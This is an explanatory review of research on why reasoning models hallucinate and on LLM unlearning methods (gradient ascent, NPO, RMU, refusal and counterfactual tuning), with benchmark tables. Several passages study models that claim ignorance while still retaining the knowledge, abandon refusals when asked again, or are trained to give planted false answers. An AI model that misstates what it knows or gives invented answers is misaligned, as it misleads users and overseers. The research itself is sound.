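Three of the four reasoning models did worse on all three tests, but o1 did better than GPT-4o on each. These finished models also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the reward. The two small "distilled" models learned to reason through supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples generated from DeepSeek-R1 rather than through reward, so their results are evidence about long-reasoning data.

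Abstaining less often could explain some of the drop on TruthfulQA, where abstentions count as truthful. It can't explain the drop on HaluEval, where the model has to choose an answer. DeepSeek-R1 fell furthest on HaluEval, almost to the 50% expected from guessing. Li and Ng read 200 of the HaluEval questions that DeepSeek-V3 got right and R1 got wrong, and attributed most of the errors to faulty reasoning steps.

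The distilled models' HaluEval scores are too low to be a good measure of knowledge. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 11.6%, far below chance. If every reply had contained a clear choice, picking the opposite answer each time would have scored 88%. Either many replies contained no choice that the scoring could recognise, or the model consistently chose the false answer. Its low scores on the other two tests are more worrying because those tests ask for free-form answers.

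Li and Ng also offer a mathematical explanation. When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the simplest training method changes the weights only when the model answers correctly. If p is the chance of a correct answer, the variance of these changes is roughly (1 − p)/p times the square of their average. That ratio is 1 when p is 50% and 99 when p is 1%, so training on hard questions is unstable. The model also has to keep trying varied answers to find one that is rewarded, and many of these will be false. A model that always gives the same wrong answer is never rewarded, so training doesn't change it.

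This better explains why a model might fail to learn correct answers than why it would lose them. If the model answers a question correctly only 1% of the time, it was already giving mostly false answers to that question before the training. GRPO, the common method that Li and Ng build on, also compares several answers to the same question and scores each against the group's average. A wrong answer therefore gets a negative score whenever another answer in its group is right, so the model can be stuck only if every answer in the group is wrong.

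Li and Ng's own experiment is the strongest evidence that training by reward need not raise the rate of false answers. Their reward added a score for the final answer to the average score of the sentences in the reasoning. Each sentence scored 1 if a source text supported it, −1 if the text contradicted it, and 0 otherwise. A correct answer with three supported sentences and one contradicted sentence therefore earned 1 + (3 − 1)/4 = 1.5. The method also adjusts how strongly training reinforces each sentence, so that a false sentence isn't reinforced just because the final answer is correct.

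They trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on 8,000 mathematics problems and 2,000 factual questions. Its rate of truthful answers rose from 38.2% to 58.4% on TruthfulQA and from 39.5% to 52.0% on HalluQA, and its GSM8K score rose from 65.2% to 89.5%. Its HaluEval score rose from 48.0% to 83.0%, but this gain may come partly from practice, because HaluEval takes its questions from HotpotQA, which also supplied some of the training questions. Unlike most comparisons in the table, this one is between the same model before and after training.

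OpenAI's reasoning models since o1 differ widely in how much they guess, as the SimpleQA results for o4-mini and GPT-5-mini showed. The fall in hallucination rate from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra must also come mainly from less guessing, since accuracy did not drop. However, OpenAI presumably changed much more than the reward between those two models.

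## What does a model say about a subject it was trained to forget?

Unlearning stops a model from giving certain correct answers. Depending on the method, the model may instead produce gibberish, invent an answer, refuse, or give a false answer that the developer chose.

Most methods minimise a loss with two parts:

total loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss

The forget loss is an average over the forget set and falls as the model stops giving the unwanted answers. The retain loss is an average over the retain set and rises as the model gets worse at what it should keep. The retain loss is usually either the ordinary training loss or a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from the original model's. The number λ sets the weight of the retain loss relative to the forget loss. The model loses other abilities if λ is too small and keeps the unwanted knowledge if λ is too large.

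*A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) divides unlearning methods into untargeted ones, which discourage the old answer without specifying what the model should say instead, and targeted ones, which also specify a new answer.

### Making the old answer less likely

Gradient ascent, the simplest untargeted method, runs ordinary training backwards. If p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to question x, the forget loss is

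gradient ascent loss = log p(y | x)

averaged over the forget set. Every tenfold drop in p lowers this loss by another 2.3, without limit, so training always has a reason to continue. The probability that the old answer loses must go to other continuations, but the loss doesn't specify which. A meaningless string lowers it just as well as "I don't know". When Yuan and colleagues asked a model trained this way where the Eiffel Tower is, it answered Paris and then repeated the word "work" over and over, although the question wasn't even in the forget set.

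Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is an attempt to prevent this collapse. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, started from a kind of training that compares a better reply with a worse one, and kept only the worse one, which here is the answer to forget:

NPO loss = (2/β) × log(1 + r^β)

Here r is the current model's probability for the old answer divided by the original model's, and β is a positive constant. The loss approaches zero as r does, and it can't go below zero. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) credits this lower bound with making NPO more stable. *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) says instead that NPO inherits gradient ascent's unlimited growth, but the formula doesn't support that.

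The push on log p can still be slow to weaken as the old answer becomes less likely. Its strength is 2r^β/(1 + r^β), where r is the answer's current probability divided by its probability at the start. The strength starts at 1, and with β at 0.1 it is still 0.77 when the answer has become a hundred times less likely. A long answer reaches that point quickly because its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

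NPO doesn't specify a replacement either, and the result seems to depend on how far the training goes. One of Yuan and colleagues' NPO models, trained to forget only 1% of a dataset about invented authors, stayed fluent. When asked for the name of an author born in Kuwait City, it answered "Fatima Al-Sabah" instead of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. Gu and colleagues' NPO model produced repeated symbols when they asked about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of its risks to the heart. In their gradient-ascent and NPO models, most of the probability for the first token of a reply went to a few tokens, often rare or irrelevant ones. *Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say* describes a tradeoff in which aggressive unlearning makes the model less useful in general and cautious unlearning risks hallucinated answers.

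### Scrambling what the model represents

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) changes the model's activations instead of targeting a particular answer. The developer picks a middle layer and a random direction u, then trains the model so that forget-set text always produces roughly the same meaningless activations there. The loss, in the form that appears in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026), is

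RMU loss = ‖h(forget text) − c·u‖² + λ × ‖h(retain text) − h₀(retain text)‖²

where h is the activation at the chosen layer, h₀ is the original model's activation, and c sets how large the meaningless activation should be. The second term keeps activations on other text close to their original values.

The loss doesn't constrain what the later layers do with the scrambled input. Dang, Pham and colleagues show mathematically in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* that the method lowers the model's confidence in its tokens, which leads to wrong or nonsensical replies. But the model can still write good English, so the replies may look fine. Gu and colleagues' RMU model answered the question about Vioxx with a fluent, made-up description.

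Yuan and colleagues' maximum-entropy method trains the model to give every token in the vocabulary the same probability on forget-set text, as an untrained model would. They hoped this would stop the model from producing anything relevant to the subject, including hallucinations. But it doesn't teach the model to say that it doesn't know.

### Training the model to refuse

Refusal training is ordinary supervised fine-tuning with the answers swapped. Yuan and colleagues pair each forget-set question with one of 100 stock replies, such as "I don't know", and minimise

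refusal loss = −log p(refusal | x)

Refusal training specifies what the model should answer without specifying what should happen to the old knowledge. Yuan and colleagues found that it had little effect on the probability of the original answer, so a model can learn to respond "I don't know" while still retaining the fact.

Refusals also spread to questions about similar subjects, because these look much like the questions in the forget set. To counter this, Yuan and colleagues added an "answer preservation" loss, which raises the probability of the right answer relative to a refusal on retained questions, and called the combination IDK+AP. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports the spread that remains with another method, which trains the model towards "No idea". Of 4,000 replies to questions on neighbouring topics, 3.4% were refusals and another 0.8% were garbled repetitions of one, which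 are both abstentions rather than false answers. The combined rate was 0.5% for questions about space missions but 9.0% for questions close to the Cod Wars.

### Planting a different answer

Counterfactual tuning uses the same loss with an invented answer in place of the refusal:

counterfactual loss = −log p(invented answer | x)

*Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) gives an early example of this kind of substitution. Before unlearning, the model identified Harry Potter as the hero of J.K. Rowling's novels. Afterwards, it identified him as "a British actor, writer, and director" and completed a sentence about Ron and Hermione with them going to the park to play basketball.

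Here the false answer is the intended result. The loss trains the model to prefer the new answer, but doesn't require it to lose the old fact or keep its invented answers consistent. For example, the same model described Harry Potter as a British actor and said his two best friends were a talking cat and a dragon.

### How often does an unlearned model admit ignorance?

Gu and colleagues compared nine methods from three families: refusal training, methods that randomise internal features, and gradient ascent with its variants. *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) sorts methods in much the same way. Neither grouping includes counterfactual tuning.

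Under Gu and colleagues' definition of honest unlearning, a model should keep its abilities and honesty on the retain set. On the forget set, it should have lost the knowledge and should consistently acknowledge this. A reply about forgotten material is dishonest if the model confidently reconstructs the knowledge or makes up an explanation or substitute. A refusal is also dishonest if the model abandons it when someone rewords the question or gently asks again.

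"Dishonest" is a strong word for some of these answers. A model that has really lost the facts about Vioxx and makes some up is guessing, not contradicting information it retains. The definition makes more sense as a standard for what the user receives, since an invented description misleads a patient whether or not the model retains the facts.

The forget set covered hazardous biology, and the test questions came from WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice benchmark on that subject. To see whether the models would admit ignorance, Gu and colleagues gave them about 1,200 of the questions without the answer options, once with a plain prompt and once with a reminder to refuse if they didn't know or weren't confident. The gradient-ascent and feature-randomising models rarely refused, even with the reminder.

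They then asked a second question after each refusal: "Are you really sure you don't know the answer to this question?" The question allowed only a yes or no answer, and they counted the refusal as maintained if the model answered yes or refused again. The table gives results for Zephyr 7B, an open chat model. BLUR is a variant of RMU designed to better protect the retain set.

| Method | Refused the first time | Share of refusals that survived | Refused both times |
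|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.9% | 83% | 1.5% |
| RMU | 1.4% | 14% | 0.2% |
| Maximum entropy | 3.6% | 87% | 3.1% |
| BLUR | 8.8% | 76% | 6.6% |
| RMU, then refusal training | 63.4% | 41% | 26.2% |

The original model answered 64.7% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, so it seldom needed to refuse. RMU removed much of that knowledge, yet the model refused no more often than before. Most of the replies that weren't refusals must therefore have been false or meaningless, though the rejection rate doesn't measure how many were of each kind.

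The smallest differences in the table mean little. Gu and colleagues detected refusals by searching for words and phrases such as "sorry" and "I don't know". When they checked this method against a language model's labels for 4,000 replies, it wrongly flagged 2.3% of the replies that weren't refusals, which is more than RMU's entire rejection rate.

Results for the other methods come from a second model with 8 billion weights, which Gu and colleagues call Llama 3 in one place and Qwen3 in another. GradDiff is gradient ascent with a retain loss, SimNPO is a simplified version of NPO, and SAM is an addition meant to make forgetting harder to undo. Random guessing would score 25% on the multiple-choice questions.

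| Method | Multiple-choice accuracy | Refused the first time | Share of refusals that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 71.1% | 5.9% | 94% |
| GradDiff | 27.8% | 0.2% | 12.5% |
| NPO | 27.7% | 0.2% | 0% |
| NPO with SAM | 26.4% | 0% | no refusals |
| SimNPO | 28.4% | 0% | no refusals |
| IDK+AP | 70.7% | 15.0% | 35% |

The gradient-ascent methods succeeded and IDK+AP failed if accuracy is the only measure, but the four models that had apparently lost the knowledge almost never answered that they didn't know. They were often too incoherent to do so. SimNPO, for example, followed instructions only 0.8% of the time in a separate test. Gu and colleagues downloaded several of these models ready-made, so gentler training might have left them more coherent.

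By contrast, IDK+AP refused more often than the original model but kept nearly all of its accuracy, which means many of its claims not to know were false. Multiplying the last two columns shows that it refused both times on 5.3% of questions, slightly less than the original model's 5.6%. On Zephyr, it refused more often and more of its refusals held the second time, but accuracy again stayed high.

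Refusal training after RMU worked much better than RMU alone, because RMU removed knowledge and refusal training taught the model what to answer instead. Even so, when the model was asked again, it repeated fewer than half of its refusals.

A model that drops its refusal at the second question hasn't necessarily given a false answer, because the question requires only a yes or no. The question is also worded as if the model had refused out of ignorance. Gu and colleagues' refusal training used replies such as "I cannot provide information about biological weapons or bioterrorism", which express unwillingness. A model that gave such a reply but still had the knowledge could truthfully answer no when asked whether it was sure it didn't know. The survival rates therefore measure how stable the refusals are, and are weaker evidence of how often the model would go on to state a falsehood.

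### Is a false answer a failure?

Most unlearning benchmarks treat a false answer as a success. WMDP's target is accuracy close to chance. Yuan and colleagues' "forget efficacy" score is 1 minus the average of several measures of how well the model still matches the true answer. A wrong name such as "Fatima Al-Sabah" improves the score because it contradicts the real one. "I don't know" would also improve it, so the score doesn't show which of the two a user would get.

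Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability*, show that models with similar drops in forget score can reveal very different amounts about a subject. They used four different rewards to train Qwen 2.5 models to forget real-world subjects. In the version with 3 billion weights, a reward for refusing lowered the benchmark's forget score by 0.26, and a reward for avoiding certain words without refusing lowered it by 0.22. On separate test questions, the model rewarded for refusing refused or avoided the subject essentially every time, while the model rewarded for avoiding words still revealed information about it in 45% of its replies. Both figures are medians over ten subjects.

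There is a principled reason to accept false answers, because unlearning traditionally aims for a model that behaves as if it had never been trained on the forget set, and such a model might well guess. Yuan and colleagues tested whether it does with TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors, each with 20 questions and answers. They took a model trained on only 90% of the authors and asked it about the rest. GPT-4o classified 74% of its answers as hallucinations. In one, the model described an author's father as a renowned makeup artist and her mother as a research scientist, when the father was a civil engineer and the mother was unemployed.

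An unlearned model that invents the parents' jobs therefore succeeds by the traditional standard. But the 74% probably depends on how the comparison model was trained. Its fine-tuning data gave definite answers about the other authors, and Kang and colleagues found that such data encourages guessing. A model trained to abstain on unfamiliar questions would set a different standard, even if it had seen no more of the forget set.

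Some newer work does penalise made-up answers. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) uses a language model judge that gives high marks to clear refusals that relate to the question and low marks to invented content.

### Should the model refuse or substitute?

One argument for substitution is that a refusal can reveal what the developer removed. If a model will talk about every councillor in a town except one, users can guess that someone asked for that person's removal. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) covers recovering the forgotten prompts from models trained to give set responses. A substitute answer also keeps a conversation going where little depends on the facts, as with Harry Potter. If the forget set is about weapons, a developer may be happy for an attacker to get a useless answer.

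Substitution is harder to defend when people might act on the answer. If a model replaces a real home address with an invented one, a stranger may live at the invented address. Yuan and colleagues point out that people may believe and spread plausible inventions, and that the person who asked to be forgotten then has to publish the truth to correct the error. That person also can't tell whether the unlearning caused the error or the model would have made it anyway. Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend that a model either avoid producing relevant content or openly show that it doesn't know.

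Gu and colleagues also reject substitution, because a fabricated answer misleads users more than an admission of uncertainty does. They add that substitution usually relies on details of a particular person or thing, so it is hard to apply to a field as broad as biology. In biology, too, a fabricated answer meant to frustrate an attacker could reach a student or patient who asked in good faith.

For real people and medical facts, refusal seems clearly better than a substitute answer, provided that the method also removes the knowledge. Gu and colleagues' remedy, ReVa, combines refusal with removal. For fiction, a substitute does little harm, though a user who asks who Harry Potter is still gets a wrong answer.

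Balbastre and colleagues propose a third kind of reply, which discusses the broader topic without revealing the forgotten details. For instance, a model asked about a forgotten novelist's best-known book might describe the novelist's literary movement. They trained four sizes of Qwen by rewarding such replies, with a language model as judge. In all four, a median of at least 98% of replies to new questions were helpful about the broader topic, and at most about 3% revealed information about the forgotten subject.

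The larger models almost never gave broad answers on their own, so supervised fine-tuning had to teach them to before such answers could be rewarded. Balbastre and colleagues checked the replies for leaks, helpfulness, refusals and changes of language, but not for truth, so a broad answer that placed the novelist in the wrong movement could have counted as helpful.

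## Does unlearning cause false answers about other subjects?

Unlearning often makes a model worse at answering questions outside the forget set, and in direct comparisons counterfactual tuning has done the most harm. It is less clear how much of that harm is invented answers, because many of the tests count made-up names, refusals and gibberish all as failures.

### Seven methods compared

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the fullest comparison in *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning*. They trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to forget famous people, using a benchmark of 200 such people introduced in *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024).

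Four of the seven methods are gradient ascent, NPO, refusal training and DPO-Rej. DPO-Rej trains the model to prefer a refusal over its old answer. The other three are forms of counterfactual tuning. CFT trains the model to reproduce invented passages about the person, DPO-CF trains it to prefer such passages over its old description of the person, and AltPO does much the same with invented answers to questions.

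The forget score covers direct questions, sentences with a gap to fill, and prompts designed to make the model reveal the facts. The retain score covers 11,379 questions about people and works linked from each target's Wikipedia page, though Ye and colleagues call this knowledge unrelated. For example, a model trained to unlearn Stephen King should no longer be able to answer who wrote *The Shining*, but should still be able to answer who played Jack Torrance in the film. HaluEval covers general material much less related to the targets, and its column gives the "non-hallucination rate", so higher is better.

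| Method | Llama: forget | Llama: retain | Llama: HaluEval | Mistral: forget | Mistral: retain | Mistral: HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 92.3% | 92.1% | 70.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% | 81.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 46.8% | 79.3% | 65.7% | 26.3% | 58.4% | 77.2% |
| NPO | 35.1% | 73.1% | 66.2% | 45.4% | 65.0% | 79.5% |
| Refusal training | 51.7% | 74.1% | 85.1% | 29.8% | 57.4% | 76.4% |
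| DPO-Rej | 45.2% | 68.9% | 91.8% | 55.6% | 68.4% | 71.5% |
| DPO-CF | 36.8% | 41.0% | 44.9% | 30.0% | 37.1% | 33.5% |
| CFT | 62.4% | 53.2% | 38.2% | 65.1% | 59.0% | 70.6% |
| AltPO | 28.1% | 52.8% | 45.4% | 28.1% | 45.5% | 56.6% |

On Llama, the HaluEval score fell by about 5 points after gradient ascent and NPO, and by 25 to 33 points after the three counterfactual methods. Ye and colleagues call the smaller falls negligible, but a developer would probably notice a 5-point rise in errors. The two refusal methods raised the score, but Ye and colleagues suspect this is because HaluEval's scoring happens to favor models that refuse too often.

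The families' results overlap more on Mistral. DPO-CF and AltPO again did the most harm, but CFT lowered the HaluEval score by 11.3 points and DPO-Rej by 10.4. Ye and colleagues used a single random seed, so small differences between methods may not be reliable. Four of the counterfactual scores are below 50%, the score expected from guessing on a balanced test with two labels, so a change in how the models reply may explain part of the drop.

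### Damage per unit of forgetting

Any training that is harsh enough will make a model forget, so Ye and colleagues divide the side effects by the amount of forgetting:

Retain Cost = fall in retain accuracy / fall in forget accuracy

Hallucination Cost = fall in HaluEval score / fall in forget accuracy

The costs below follow from the scores in the table above.

| Method | Llama: Retain Cost | Llama: Hallucination Cost | Mistral: Retain Cost | Mistral: Hallucination Cost |
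|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| NPO | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.51 | 0.07 |
| Refusal training | 0.44 | −0.35 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| DPO-Rej | 0.49 | −0.45 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| DPO-CF | 0.92 | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| CFT | 1.30 | 1.09 | 1.59 | 0.76 |
| AltPO | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.49 |

A few of these values differ from those printed in the paper. For CFT on Llama, the paper gives a Hallucination Cost of 1.235, but dividing the 32.6-point fall by the 29.9-point fall gives 1.09.

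A Retain Cost above 1 means the model lost more of what it should have kept than of what it should have forgotten. This happened with CFT on both models. But such a ratio also rises when a method removes little of the target knowledge. On Llama, CFT lowered the HaluEval score by only 7 points more than DPO-CF did, yet its Hallucination Cost is more than twice as high because it removed about half as much of the target knowledge. The raw drops in score better indicate what users would notice.

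### TruthfulQA and TriviaQA after forgetting one person

Two years earlier, Jin and colleagues tested side effects on more familiar benchmarks. They made the model forget one person at a time and averaged the results over 100 people. The table gives their results for Llama 3 8B. Their "DPO" method is the one called DPO-CF above. The TruthfulQA column gives the MC1 score, and the TriviaQA column gives the word overlap between the reply and the reference answer.

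| Method | Forget score | MMLU | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 79.6 | 65.7 | 36.8 | 53.5 |
| Gradient ascent, all weights | 41.9 | 64.9 | 35.9 | 52.5 |
| NPO, all weights | 26.2 | 64.8 | 34.9 | 41.2 |
| Refusal training, all weights | 33.1 | 65.4 | 34.9 | 59.3 |
| DPO-CF, all weights | 41.9 | 64.1 | 31.5 | 25.8 |
| Gradient ascent, adapter | 61.3 | 64.7 | 36.6 | 52.8 |
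| NPO, adapter | 69.7 | 64.9 | 36.0 | 54.0 |
| Refusal training, adapter | 60.5 | 64.5 | 33.6 | 58.2 |
| DPO-CF, adapter | 69.5 | 65.6 | 34.5 | 55.5 |
| Steering, weights unchanged | 34.8 | 64.8 | 37.6 | 17.9 |

Gradient ascent and DPO-CF have the same forget score when they train all the weights, so they are easy to compare. Gradient ascent lowered the model's TriviaQA score by 1 point, while DPO-CF lowered it by nearly 28 points, more than half the original score. Jin and colleagues attribute the larger drop to DPO-CF rewarding the model for fabrication.

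The adapters look harmless by comparison, but they also removed much less of the target knowledge. Ye and colleagues used adapters in all their experiments and still found large side effects, so using an adapter doesn't protect other knowledge if the training is strong enough.

The effect was much weaker in a second model, Phi-3 Mini. Training all of its weights with DPO-CF lowered its forget score from 51.8 to 26.6, but lowered its TruthfulQA score only from 46.4 to 45.1 and left its TriviaQA score at 15.1. The TriviaQA score was so low that it had little room to fall, but the small change on TruthfulQA suggests that training on invented answers doesn't harm every model equally.

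A lower TriviaQA score doesn't necessarily mean that a model has lost facts. Steering, shown in the last row of the table, lowered the score more than any of the training methods did, but it doesn't change the weights, so it can't have erased facts from them. DPO-CF could also have left many facts in place and made them harder for the model to produce.

### Contradictory inventions

Ye and colleagues propose two reasons why counterfactual tuning does so much harm. One is that the invented facts contradict one another. Developers usually have a language model write hundreds of passages about the target, often without checking them against each other. One passage might say that Stephen King was born in Beijing and another might say Tokyo. Other contradictions are harder to spot, such as an invented father and grandfather who could not belong to the same family.

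Ye and colleagues calculated the gradient for each passage to see how such passages affect training. A gradient is a list of numbers that describes how the loss changes with each weight, and training moves the weights in the opposite direction. They compared pairs of gradients using cosine similarity. A positive similarity means that training on either passage moves the weights in broadly the same direction. When the similarity is negative, learning one passage tends to undo what was learned from the other, and the weights may move a long way with little benefit.

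Fewer than 10% of pairs of true passages had negative similarity, compared with nearly half of the pairs of invented ones. Ye and colleagues then created a consistent invented profile for each person by changing facts such as birthplace, education and family so that they still fitted together. They generated 500 passages from each profile and used a program to reject any that departed from it. The average similarity rose to 0.694, and almost no negative pairs remained. Consistency may not be the only reason, because 500 passages that restate one short profile are also more alike than passages written independently.

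They next trained Llama on mixtures of consistent and unchecked passages.

| Share of consistent passages | Forget | Retain | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 48.8% | 57.2% | 51.0% | 47.5% |
| 50% | 50.2% | 57.7% | 50.3% | 47.6% |
| 90% | 50.9% | 63.4% | 50.8% | 47.8% |
| 100% | 37.6% | 56.6% | 51.3% | 44.1% |

Making the invented passages fully consistent improved forgetting by 11 points but did not fix the side effects. Retain accuracy was still about 35 points below the original model's, and the TriviaQA score was 3.4 points lower than with unchecked passages. Ye and colleagues conclude that even a small share of contradictory passages spoils the result. This is true of forgetting, but retain accuracy was highest when 10% of the passages were unchecked.

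Relative to the original model, the Retain Cost was 0.80 with unchecked passages and 0.65 with consistent ones. In the main comparison, CFT with unchecked passages had a Retain Cost of 1.30. The 0.50 difference between the two results for unchecked passages presumably comes from different training settings, and it is much larger than the 0.15 improvement from consistency. Contradictions therefore seem to explain only a modest part of the damage.

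### A habit of making things up

The other proposed cause is hallucination spillover. Ye and colleagues argue that a model trained to state falsehoods about one person may learn to make things up in general, just as refusals can spread beyond the forget set. Domingues and colleagues' results make this plausible, because training on made-up answers led some of their models to give false answers on new subjects.

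Ye and colleagues define spillover as a rise in the probability of a wrong answer on an unrelated question q with right answer a*:

P(unlearned model's answer to q ≠ a*) > P(original model's answer to q ≠ a*)

They say this differs from ordinary forgetting because the model has become more inclined to fabricate. But their inequality doesn't distinguish the two, since it would also hold for a model that has forgotten the answer, refuses to give it or can only repeat one word.

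The experiment with consistent inventions could have helped to separate the two causes. If training on falsehoods creates a habit of fabrication, the habit should appear even when the falsehoods don't contradict each other. But Ye and colleagues did not report HaluEval scores for the models trained on consistent passages. TruthfulQA scores barely changed, but this is weak evidence because the test's multiple-choice version doesn't require the model to write anything.

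### Losses that standard tests miss

Unlearning methods that don't use invented facts can also do more damage than their benchmark scores reflect. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, looked for "knowledge holes", which are harmless questions that the original model answers well and the unlearned model answers badly. A question doesn't count if the forget set contains the answer.

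Ko and colleagues searched in two ways. For nearby subjects, a language model picked keywords from each text in the forget set and wrote a harmless question about each keyword. Instructions for a pipe bomb might lead to a question about how farmers use potassium nitrate. For more distant subjects, they used reinforcement learning to train Llama 2 7B to write questions that the unlearned model answered badly, with extra reward for variety. They kept the questions that earned the highest reward, then removed invalid questions and near-duplicates.

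A language model graded the replies from 1 to 10. The table shows the share of replies graded 1, along with scores on two standard tests. LLMU combines gradient ascent with training on irrelevant replies. GAKL is gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on the retain set. NPOGD is NPO with ordinary training on the retain set.

| Method | Lowest grade, nearby questions | Lowest grade, searched questions | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
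|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 38.5% | 89.4% | 53.5% → 51.2% | 56.0% → 60.7% |
| GAKL | 75.2% | 89.4% | 53.5% → 51.6% | 56.0% → 58.1% |
| NPOGD | 31.7% | 82.3% | 53.5% → 53.6% | 56.0% → 57.5% |
| RMU | 45.7% | 98.7% | 58.5% → 57.4% | 55.3% → 55.3% |

The original models got the lowest grade on at most 1% of either set. RMU's 98.7% is 74 of 75 questions, but the search had selected those questions because the model failed on them, so the figure doesn't measure RMU's failure rate on ordinary questions. The nearby questions are a fairer test, because Ko and colleagues wrote them without looking at the unlearned models' replies.

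MMLU missed the damage partly because a model that can't write a coherent paragraph may still pick the right multiple-choice option. TruthfulQA was a poor check because it was the retain set for LLMU, GAKL and NPOGD, so those models had trained on its questions. MT-Bench, which grades written replies out of 10, did detect some damage, with scores falling by 0.3 to 1.6 points. A fixed test can also miss gaps in knowledge that differ from one method to the next.

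The length of unlearning training strongly affects how well the model answers nearby questions. After 600 steps of LLMU, the model still gave harmful answers to 4% of the forget-set requests, and only 0.6% of its replies to nearby questions got the lowest grade. Ko and colleagues trained it for another 140 steps to remove the last harmful answers, and the share of lowest grades rose to 38.5%. But even after 600 steps, the reward-trained question writer could find many nearby questions that the model answered badly.

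Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, measured how far the damage spreads. They generated about 353,000 multiple-choice questions on Wikipedia topics at different distances from the hazardous biology in WMDP, then tested eight unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B. At each distance x, they calculated

ripple effect at x = average over topics at distance x of (accuracy before − accuracy after)

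All eight methods did the most damage close to the target. For most of them the damage faded with distance, but there were steep losses at every distance with GradDiff and with TAR, which is designed to resist later tampering. When Rinberg and colleagues repeated the test on other base models, the results for RMU and another method, ELM, were almost the same, so the choice of method seems to matter more than the choice of model.

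Interference would produce this fading pattern. But a model that has to choose from four options can't invent an answer, so the results show a loss of accuracy rather than fabrication.

### Fabrication or general damage?

Most of the evidence suggests that methods that only suppress the old answers cause general damage. Ko and colleagues' GAKL model repeated the word "here" when asked how to tell whether a mushroom is edible. Their LLMU model answered a question about keeping teeth healthy with a sentence about eating raw fish. Such replies are useless, but they are not definite answers that a user might believe. *RWKU* reports that gradient ascent began to break the model when it had to forget 30 people at once. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes a model that collapsed completely under gradient ascent and repeated "always" even when asked about world facts.

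Counterfactual tuning (CFT) probably adds fabrication to this damage. In Ye and colleagues' experiment, gradient ascent, refusal training and CFT did similar harm to Mistral's nearby knowledge, each lowering retain accuracy by 23 to 25 points. But the HaluEval score fell by 11.3 points after CFT and by only 4.7 and 5.5 after the other two. If general damage were the only cause, the three falls should have been similar. However, the difference of about 6 points is small for a single run, and HaluEval only tests whether a model can recognise false statements.

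More direct evidence comes from free-form text. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) compared Llama 2 7B with the version that Eldan and Russinovich had trained to forget Harry Potter. Both models continued the same prompts. One language model proposed descriptions of how the continuations differed, and another tested whether each description helped it tell which model had written new continuations.

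On prompts from BOLD, a large collection designed to reveal stereotypes, about 10 of 50 descriptions passed this test. According to the descriptions that passed, the unlearned model more often gave people the wrong roles, contradicted itself, supplied unsupported numbers and replaced facts with vague invented stories. It also left more blanks and repeated more of the prompt, so not all the change was fabrication. On TruthfulQA prompts, fewer than 1 in 15 descriptions passed on average.

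The effect was mild. Pope and colleagues used AUC to score how well each description separated the models, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The highest AUC for the unlearned model was 0.644, so given one reply from each model, the judge would rank them correctly about 64% of the time. The judge had no reference answers, so "more incorrect statements" describes the general pattern, not a measured error rate.

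A model that gives false answers may still contain the true facts. In *RESTOR*, Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on passages containing false facts about 50 people, which lowered its accuracy on questions about them from 65.8% to as little as 44.5%. Unlearning the false passages with NPO raised accuracy to 63.9%, although the retain set contained none of the true facts. Using gradient ascent instead lowered accuracy further, to 38.0%, and made other plausible wrong answers more likely on questions whose answers the false passages had corrupted.

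Those questions concerned the same people as the false passages, so the result is only indirect evidence about other subjects. Recovery depended on how the false facts had entered the model. In a harsher version, Rezaei and colleagues put five famous people's names into Wikipedia passages about other people. Accuracy fell from 67.3% to 30.9%, and no unlearning method raised it above 32.4%.

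## Which changes of answer format can look like factual error?

Fine-tuning or unlearning can lower a model's score on a factual test by changing the form of its answers, even when the model has lost no knowledge. The model may write longer answers, choose a different letter on multiple-choice questions or refuse to answer more often. A change in format can also hide a real loss of knowledge.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, express the problem as a formula. Applied to factual questions, it becomes

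measured accuracy = s × π + (1 − c) × (1 − π)

where π is the true share of correct answers, s is the share of correct answers that the test marks correct, and c is the share of wrong answers that it marks wrong. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly both before and after fine-tuning, and the test never accepts a wrong answer (c = 1). If the test recognises 95% of the correct answers beforehand but only 80% afterwards, because the model now words them differently, measured accuracy drops from 57% to 48%.

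A change in answer format can also hide a real drop in accuracy. If true accuracy falls from 60% to 52% while the share of correct answers that the test marks as correct rises from 80% to 95%, measured accuracy goes up slightly, from 48% to 49.4%. A flaw that affects both versions of the model equally can make a change look smaller but can't create or reverse one, provided the test is better than chance.

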